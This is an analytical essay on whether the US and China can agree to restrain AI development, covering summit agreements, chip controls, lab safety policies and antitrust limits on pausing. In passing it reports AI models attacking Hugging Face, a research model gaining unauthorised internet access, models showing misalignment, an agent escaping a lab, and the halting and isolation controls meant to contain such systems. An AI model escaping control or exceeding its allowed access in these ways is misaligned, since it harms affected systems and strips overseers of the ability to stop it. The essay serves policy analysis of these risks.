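The size of the lead is one factor that would help show whether restraint is rational. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, or pause to make their AI as safe as possible. When the states are level, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas give an assurance game if the harm from losing control is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times the benefit of winning safely. Below that range both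 states race, and above it each would pause whatever the other did.

Now suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both take the same precautions. The leader would pause on its own once the cost exceeded about 1.4, but the state behind would keep racing until the cost reached about 3.6. A lead can therefore make restraint easier for the leader and harder for its rival. If the US lead is only a few months, as Bessent has said, the two countries are probably closer to the first case. It would help to know how quickly each could catch up after a pause, but their released models don't reveal this.

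Whether leaders believe that humans could lose control of AI matters just as much, because they act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues think that this belief is growing. They cite the more than 30,000 people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, polls showing public concern, and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park later that year. Most of this is evidence about researchers and the public, and governments give up little by signing a declaration. A leader giving up something valuable would be more convincing. According to Axios, Sam Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. That shows real concern, but OpenAI also needed to fix its security, so the pause is weaker evidence of whether the company would stop for a danger it shared with its rivals.

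The value of being first is the hardest to judge. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the loser of an evenly matched race keeps 30% of the benefit instead of nothing, the cost at which mutual pausing becomes stable falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. However, money already committed to the race makes pausing less attractive. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so a pause could be expensive long before anyone won or lost.

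Competing countries may also value winning differently. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be more focused on building frontier models and China on putting them to wide use. If so, China would lose less by coming second, and it might be in an assurance game while the United States was in a prisoner's dilemma. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, so at least one of China's largest companies aims to build advanced AI as well as use it.

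## What the United States and China have agreed, and what blocks more

A government's agreements are better evidence of how much it values restraint than what its leaders say in interviews. American and Chinese presidents reached some kind of understanding about AI at four meetings between November 2024 and November 2026. None of these understandings limits how much AI either country builds, or how fast.

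### Lima, November 2024

At the unsuccessful Geneva talks of May 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

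Accounts differ on how much the agreement covers. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would rule out, for example, software that helps a general interpret radar signals. Asia Society's wording covers only the decision to launch nuclear weapons, so it would allow that software and restrict each country's armed forces much less.

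The understanding is a statement by two leaders, not a treaty, and neither side can check that the other is complying. An inspector would need access to some of a country's most secret systems, and even then might find an officer who approves whatever the computer recommends. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, valued the understanding mainly as proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI, and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue.

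### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent had publicly mentioned guardrails, but Asia Society found that the US government had issued no equivalent statement.

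The two governments also gave different accounts of the summit as a whole. The White House wrote in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that the presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and China used nearly the same phrase. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two readouts and concluded that the governments meant different things by it, with Washington advertising a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine. Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity" because each government could claim success at home.

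Four months passed before the AI talks took place. In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that Bessent would lead the American side and that Beijing would need about a month to choose which ministries to send. China wanted technical rather than political discussions, although it had sent diplomats to Geneva. The two teams discussed AI alongside trade shortly before the next summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

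### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the most detailed agreement so far, and both governments published accounts of it. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". Both accounts include a commitment to a communication channel for incidents.

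The difference in names matters more than the difference in dates. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the technology in general "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use that name. The Chinese text doesn't use it. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person, so someone reading only the American text might think the channel was for extreme cases. The Chinese text covers AI incidents of any kind.

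Neither text defines an incident. According to Stan, the United States had proposed before the summit an alert system for incidents that amounted to national security threats, but it is unclear whether China accepted that threshold. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to the Chinese account, the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so the memorandum was also unfinished.

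CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Agreeing to the groups was still a change of tone. Earlier in September, after several prominent AI executives called for stricter regulation, Trump had dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that Chinese leaders and state-backed media had likewise called Dario Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States win.

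American officials were also careful to limit what they had agreed to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

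American and Chinese accounts differ on what the presidents agreed about AI in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had also agreed on military AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither agreement. It reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's proposal, but explicitly reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship.

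Bessent's version of the military understanding would go well beyond Lima, because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons. But its scope is unclear. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an order would break the first rule but probably not the second, which is narrower. It is also unclear how much a person would have to do. For example, the understanding might allow an officer to approve a list of targets on Monday and leave the software to attack them on Friday.

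On the day he spoke of guardrails, Trump also said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible if each country sets its own guardrails or the two countries agree on them together, but they leave little room for an international inspection body.

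It is unknown whether the dialogue promised for November took place. It was still pending on 17 November, and neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of what Bessent said on returning home mentions it. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the dialogue.

| Meeting | What they reportedly agreed | Does it bind anyone? | Can the other side check? | Do both describe it alike? |
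| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lima, 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | No; a statement by two presidents | No | Asia Society attributes it to both presidents, but accounts differ on its scope |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks between governments on AI | No | Yes; each side knows whether the other turns up | No; only Beijing formally announced it |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | No; the texts contain no penalties | Partly; each can test the line but not whether the other reports everything | Mostly, apart from the name and date |
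| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | No; neither side has published a text | No | No; both claims come from American officials |

The easiest promises to check are those to hold talks, while the ones that would restrain anyone are vague, secret or reported by only one side.

### Chip export controls

Some obstacles to a stronger agreement come from mistrust, and would disappear if each government could see what the other was doing and be sure of what it intended. Others would remain even then, because the two governments want incompatible things. American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China are mainly an obstacle of the second kind.

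On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits again. The new rules also cover chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy under licence. He argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

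Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back, which makes it suspicious of safety talks. Sullivan said Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators broadly agree that more controls will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Some also thought Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared it was losing the race.

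Better information would settle part of this. If American officials could confirm that a cluster of chips did only civilian work, they would have less reason to keep chips from its owner. But Bessent argues for keeping a lead over China, and a Chinese government that wants to catch up can't accept that, however well it understands American motives.

The two sides also disagree about whether the controls belong in the talks. The Chinese delegation raised them in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander want to exclude them, along with open-source policy and access to American models, and other American experts reject any exchange of chips for safety promises. Leaving chips out protects the talks from a dispute they can't resolve, but it leaves China little to gain from the talks except safety. Chinese officials will then make concessions only if they are worried about AI themselves.

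Trading chips for safety might achieve less than either side assumes. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Beijing's fear of hidden back doors in American chips may be another reason. If China doesn't want the chips it can already buy, only much better ones would persuade it to accept limits, and Washington is least willing to sell those.

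The controls on rented computing could also make it harder to verify a limit later. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, for example, leaves records with a foreign provider. If it moves the work to Chinese chips at home, outsiders will probably see less of it. American officials may reasonably decide that slowing Chinese developers is worth this loss of information.

### Distillation

The White House has accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. The accusation has led to a dispute about both facts and rules. Asia Times expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the September agenda, but China's list of eight outcomes doesn't mention it.

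Whether a particular company did the copying is a question of fact, and this part of the dispute is about trust. An American developer can look for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, but it may struggle to show who was behind them. To prove its case to Chinese officials, it might have to hand over customer records and explain how it detects copying, which would help others avoid detection. A neutral examiner could reduce this problem by seeing the records and reporting only a conclusion, much as a trusted facility could for data centres.

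Agreement on the facts wouldn't end the dispute. American companies spend billions of dollars on their models and want to stop competitors from getting a similar result cheaply. Chinese developers who are short of chips benefit from any method that needs fewer of them. Chinese commentators already expect Washington to keep tightening its controls, so they could easily see the accusation as an excuse to do so. The two governments' 2015 agreement on the theft of trade secrets is also a discouraging precedent, since it depended on judging a hacker's intent and didn't last.

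Asia Society says AI and cybersecurity are especially sensitive for the two countries to discuss, partly because of distillation and Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure. A company that believes a competitor has copied its model will be reluctant to explain how it tests that model. Asia Society thinks the misuse of AI to make biological or nuclear weapons may be an easier place to start, because neither country wants this ability to spread to others and China's AI safety framework names the danger.

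American officials can't consistently claim both that Chinese AI progress depends on distilling American models and that China would take the lead if American developers paused. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, a pause would slow them too, because they would have nothing newer to copy. If they don't, the accusation of distillation matters less to the race.

### The Chinese broadcaster's two conditions

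The Center for American Progress saw a possible opening in a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV. In it, CCTV asked the United States and China to keep security threats separate from technological competition, and asked Washington to prove first that its rules bind American companies.

Washington would find it hard to accept the separation, because it uses security to justify its policy on competition. Bessent defends the American lead as protection against cyberattacks. If the two governments drew up a list of genuine threats, Chinese negotiators would probably argue that anything left off it, including most chip sales, was ordinary commerce that the United States had no good reason to restrict. A narrow list for the incident channel alone would avoid that dispute, because it would imply nothing about trade. It could cover, for instance, an AI system that is damaging a hospital or power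 grid in the other country.

The demand for binding rules exposes a weakness in the American position. Developers take part in government testing voluntarily, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can't stop a release. If Trump promised Xi that no American company would train a certain kind of model, Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that Washington was able to keep the promise, even if they believed it was willing to, because no law would stop a company from training one. More openness wouldn't reassure them, since it would only confirm that no such law existed.

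China has detailed rules for registering and testing models, but Asia Society finds that it still lacks a body with clear authority to assess the risks of frontier AI.

The post should not be treated as Beijing's final position. China held the September talks and agreed to the incident channel although Washington had met neither demand, so the demands were evidently not conditions for talking. China may raise them again as conditions for a limit on development, where they would matter much more.

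### Divided authority in both governments

Even if Trump and Xi wanted the same thing, their officials might not be able to deliver it. Asia Society considers mistrust and rivalry fundamental but thinks weak institutions may be the more immediate constraint, because the officials who can test a model rarely make policy.

The American government has made its own problem worse. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, but it has no clear role in the talks with China. Bessent leads those talks with a small staff, while the Commerce Department controls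 chip exports. He had voiced disagreements with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chips, but played them down after Shenzhen.

China divides responsibility for AI among its ministries for cyberspace, industry, science, foreign affairs and state security, its planning agency and its armed forces. That may explain why Beijing took so long in the summer to choose a delegation. The ministries may have been arguing about who should go, but an American official who already suspected China of stalling could have read the delay as proof.

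This is a problem of capacity more than of trust or interest, and each government can build its own capacity without the other's consent. The Geneva talks lacked that capacity. Diplomats and White House staff ran them, and both the channel and the State Department post behind it disappeared after the change of president. Asia Society expects that a more durable channel, in which technical bodies exchange test methods under political supervision, will take at least one or two years to build. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a simpler remedy, in which each delegation would pair senior officials with technical experts, starting as early as the next meeting.

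### What "loss of control" means

Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, and Bessent wants human judgement in command. They may not be talking about the same danger. Consider three events:

- An AI agent copies itself out of a laboratory, and its developers can't shut it down.
- An army lets software choose targets because its generals think the software is faster.
- A criminal downloads an open-weight model and uses it to attack a bank.

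By "loss of control", AI safety researchers usually mean only the escaped agent, because in the other cases the software is doing what somebody wants. Bessent's remarks about Shenzhen concern the army. In September Xi spoke of guarding against the "misuse or malicious use" of AI, which best fits criminal use. A joint statement in favour of human control could therefore satisfy both presidents without committing either to act on escaped agents.

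Unofficial talks have made some progress. In Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 American and Chinese participants worked through specific scenarios and compared what each side meant by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Scenarios are useful for this because two people can agree on a definition and still disagree when they apply it to a particular accident.

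Differences over what terms mean are probably the easiest obstacle to remove, but governments don't always want to remove them. Vague wording helped both sides claim success in Beijing, and a precise definition might show that they had agreed on very little. An incident channel needs precise definitions, because an official who learns that a model has got into foreign computers has to know whether to call.

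Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call without either side giving up chips, secrets or its competitive position. If they can't agree on that, they are unlikely to agree soon on limiting AI development.

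## Whether governments and AI companies can trust each other

A government can promise other states only what it can monitor and enforce at home. Past limits on missiles covered weapons that governments had ordered and paid for, but companies build most frontier AI for their own customers. Both China and the United States have this problem, but most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where the government and a leading developer spent much of 2026 in court.

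### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy set out the safeguards that each level of capability would require. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger filters and better protection against theft. Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer includes that commitment, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

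Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the danger was low, but passing them didn't show that the danger was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models came out before the studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but governments had become more interested in growth and competitiveness. Anthropic also doubted that one company could provide the strongest safeguards it had envisaged. According to RAND, protecting a model from the most capable state hackers isn't currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

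The new policy also relies on the argument that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

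Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than many people thought. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the second allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless.

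When Anthropic removed the commitment, it announced and explained the change and kept the safeguards it already had. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company wouldn't have kept. Still, the removal came just as the next safeguards were about to become very expensive, which is when a government would most want to rely on the commitment. The June offer to slow down if other developers verifiably do the same is easier to believe because it commits Anthropic to less, but it's also less useful to a state that wants a company to stop first.

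A less noticed change concerns automated research, which the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" most want to be able to slow. Anthropic had promised that once a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher, it would explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The threshold is now a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. At that point Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument for safety, but it doesn't commit to making one if others don't.

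Anthropic has replaced the old commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals, on which it grades its own progress, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead, and they cover some models that only its own staff can use. The February version of the policy required an outside expert to review a report only if Anthropic had redacted it heavily and the model could do the work of large, top-tier research teams. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, so a government relying on the February text would already have had to check whether it still applied.

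### OpenAI's safety cases and halting controls

OpenAI changed its rules after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. In August it was rewriting a safety document that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and Altman said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI described its new system in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. It now prepares safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

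OpenAI has also shown that it will stop work to its own disadvantage. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. But in both this pause and the one after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was fixing its own fault, so they are weak evidence that it would stop for the sake of an agreement with China.

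| What the company offers | What an outsider could confirm | What the outsider would have to take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | That a report came out on time and its reasoning is sound | The redacted passages, and Anthropic's choice of which internal models to include |
| Anthropic's Roadmap | That Anthropic published its goals and graded itself | That the grades are fair |
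| OpenAI's safety cases | That the argument follows from the evidence, if OpenAI shares both | That OpenAI left nothing out and tested the model it actually uses |
| OpenAI's halting system | How long a test job takes to stop | That the system controls every job, and that someone would give the order |
| OpenAI's training without internet access | That an inspected cluster has no outside connection | That nobody connects it after the inspectors leave |

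An inspector could check the 35 seconds in an afternoon, but it is harder to establish whether anyone would give the order in time. OpenAI missed the early warnings of the July incident, so a faster switch would have made little difference there.

The law fills only some of these gaps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules, covers its released models but covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A rival state would probably worry most about the internal models.

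### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

Companies have their own reasons to be wary of governments. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

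Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, traces the dispute to January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February, the day the new scaling policy took effect, he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and three days later officials ordered its removal within 180 days. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude for Pentagon work either. President Trump also directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

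Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, and the courts reached different conclusions. According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco said the measures didn't seem "tailored to the stated national security concern" and asked whether the government was punishing Anthropic for making a contract dispute public. On 26 March she temporarily blocked both the label and Trump's directive (Fortune, 2026). Press Rundown reports that a San Francisco judge found one designation unlawful in August.

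The other designation has survived so far. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it, although the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On 25 September, the court upheld it by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Writing on 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive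 Panels Before*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon says it can't let a private company dictate how the armed forces use their tools in a national security emergency. There is a good democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's management. An officer in the middle of an operation also can't stop to negotiate a licence. But limiting the military to lawful uses is a weak constraint on a new technology, because Congress may not have regulated it yet. A company that doubts its model is fit for some purpose also has an ordinary commercial reason to refuse to sell it for that purpose.

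The Pentagon's argument justifies buying from someone else, but it is a much weaker justification for a label that also restricts what other companies may use. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Other developers have already seen what can happen to a company that refuses. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

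The dispute also affects what the United States can offer China. Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions. A supplier's refusal to let its model run fully autonomous weapons would have given Chinese officials some evidence, independent of the US government, that humans were involved. If every contract allows all lawful uses, Chinese officials can rely only on what the US government tells them.

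### A suspended model and an unpublished framework

The Commerce Department gave companies another reason for caution on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed the executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to RANE (2026), the department's order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and the White House was worried about Chinese access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* recounts that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July (*Fable's Return and Fallout*).

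A government may need to act that quickly when a model can find weaknesses in banks and power stations, because officials can't always wait for a court to hear both sides. Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly opposes the administration's approach, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that companies now need permission that no law requires. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July OpenAI had received approval for a broad launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the executive order created an involuntary preapproval system in practice. According to Just Security, the administration couldn't lawfully have made such a system mandatory without authority from Congress.

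Around the end of July, officials completed the "voluntary framework" required by the order, but they haven't published it. Sources briefed on it told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). During the 30-day review before release, the developer must limit its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. The government decides which "trusted partners" receive a model early, and smaller developers don't know whether they will be among them.

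The government has some reason for secrecy. Developers might use a published threshold to stay just below it, and attackers might learn from a published test which abilities officials have overlooked. The executive order therefore classifies the threshold and the cybersecurity benchmarks, but not the framework itself. Asked about this, a White House official said officials wouldn't "broadcast" everything just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

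More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the records. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages and include the seven-page framework (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026). It cited national security, commercial confidentiality and the president's right to private advice. Twenty-eight of the withheld records identify trusted partners, so competitors can't check whether officials chose those partners fairly. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access before an election and denying it to the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened,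 but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

China's state broadcaster had asked for proof that American rules bind American companies, and the suspension shows that Washington can get a model off the market within hours. But export controls determine who may have a model. They didn't prevent Anthropic from training another one, as an agreement on pacing would have to. Foreign officials also can't rely on a framework they aren't allowed to read. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that even allies don't know whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute might lose the early access that let it test GPT-6 Astra before release.

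### Why an agreement to pause might be illegal

Companies might prefer to agree on a pause among themselves, without governments. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic has proposed.

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat the most harmful kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or cut output, as illegal per se, meaning companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it.

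If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to train a more capable model for six months, customers would wait longer for better products, while each company kept selling its existing models without fear that a competitor would overtake it. A court could see this as an agreement to cut output, in which case evidence that the pause had made a disaster less likely might not help the companies. Safety can be a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings.

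Legal uncertainty may already be limiting more modest cooperation. According to Lawfare, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would draw regulators' attention. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about attempts to copy their models, but weren't sure what they could lawfully tell one another.

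Legal suspicion of a pause is reasonable, since a pause could favour incumbents. Singh makes a related criticism of Project Glasswing, an exclusive consortium that Anthropic formed to find and repair software flaws with Claude Mythos. Singh wants regulators to make sure the consortium doesn't become a front for a cartel.

Lawyers have suggested ways around the antitrust problem. One is for AI researchers to form a professional body, like those for doctors and lawyers, with ethical standards that forbid members to build unsafe AI. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* argues that courts could plausibly judge such standards under the rule of reason, provided they don't directly affect price or output and they correct a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge how safe a model is. It doesn't predict that the standards would survive. The output condition is hard to meet,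 because a rule that stopped companies from training their next models would almost by definition affect output. Nor does calling a rule ethical guarantee that it will survive, since the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding in 1978 even though the society defended it as an ethical rule.

Companies could instead ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. This would be quicker than changing the law, but the department could change its mind and other parties could still sue. Each company could also decide alone to slow down, since an independent decision isn't an agreement. But Anthropic would stop only if it could verify that the others had too, and competitors who exchange details of their training plans create a new antitrust risk. They could reduce that risk by giving the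 details to an independent inspector, who would tell the others only whether each company had stopped.

The safest route is for Congress to require the pause or exempt it from antitrust law. Companies that obey a law requiring the pause aren't conspiring with one another, and the law would also bind any developer that refused to join. This is partly why it makes sense for the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" to address the government as well as their employers. A pause across several countries might need similar permission from competition authorities elsewhere.

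### Making promises easier to check

Independent audits could check much of what companies now ask outsiders to take on trust. An auditor could read an unredacted Risk Report, compare it with the original test results and find out whether OpenAI's halting system controls every job. Anthropic already has a third party check each year whether it has followed its main procedures, but this covers only compliance with its own rules. Anthropic argues that wider review isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations do it. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to hire such organisations would encourage people to set them up. An auditor may be reluctant to criticise a company that selects and pays it, so a government would have more reason to trust one appointed by somebody else. Companies would then want assurance that officials couldn't use the findings against them in a contract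 dispute.

Government testing avoids the problem of who pays. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). But under the unpublished framework, officials have reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Tests at that stage are useful to future customers but reveal little about a laboratory's research models, such as the one that did most of the damage in July. The same government also buys AI for its armed forces, so a company may wonder whether officials are looking for dangers or capabilities they could use.

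Employees see more than any visiting inspector. Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Reports with staff who have regular clearance, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading. They can also report violations of the policy anonymously, but those reports go to the company itself. California's law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but an American who told Chinese inspectors about a secret training run might still be prosecuted for revealing secrets. An agreement between states would need to name an international body that employees in both countries could lawfully report to, and each government would have to change its secrecy laws to allow this. Neither government is likely to do so for military projects.

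Published rules would let outsiders see what companies and officials have to do. California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic meets these requirements mainly through a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from its scaling policy, so it can drop a promise from the scaling policy without necessarily breaking the law. A government that wanted to offer such a promise to another state would have to write it into legislation.

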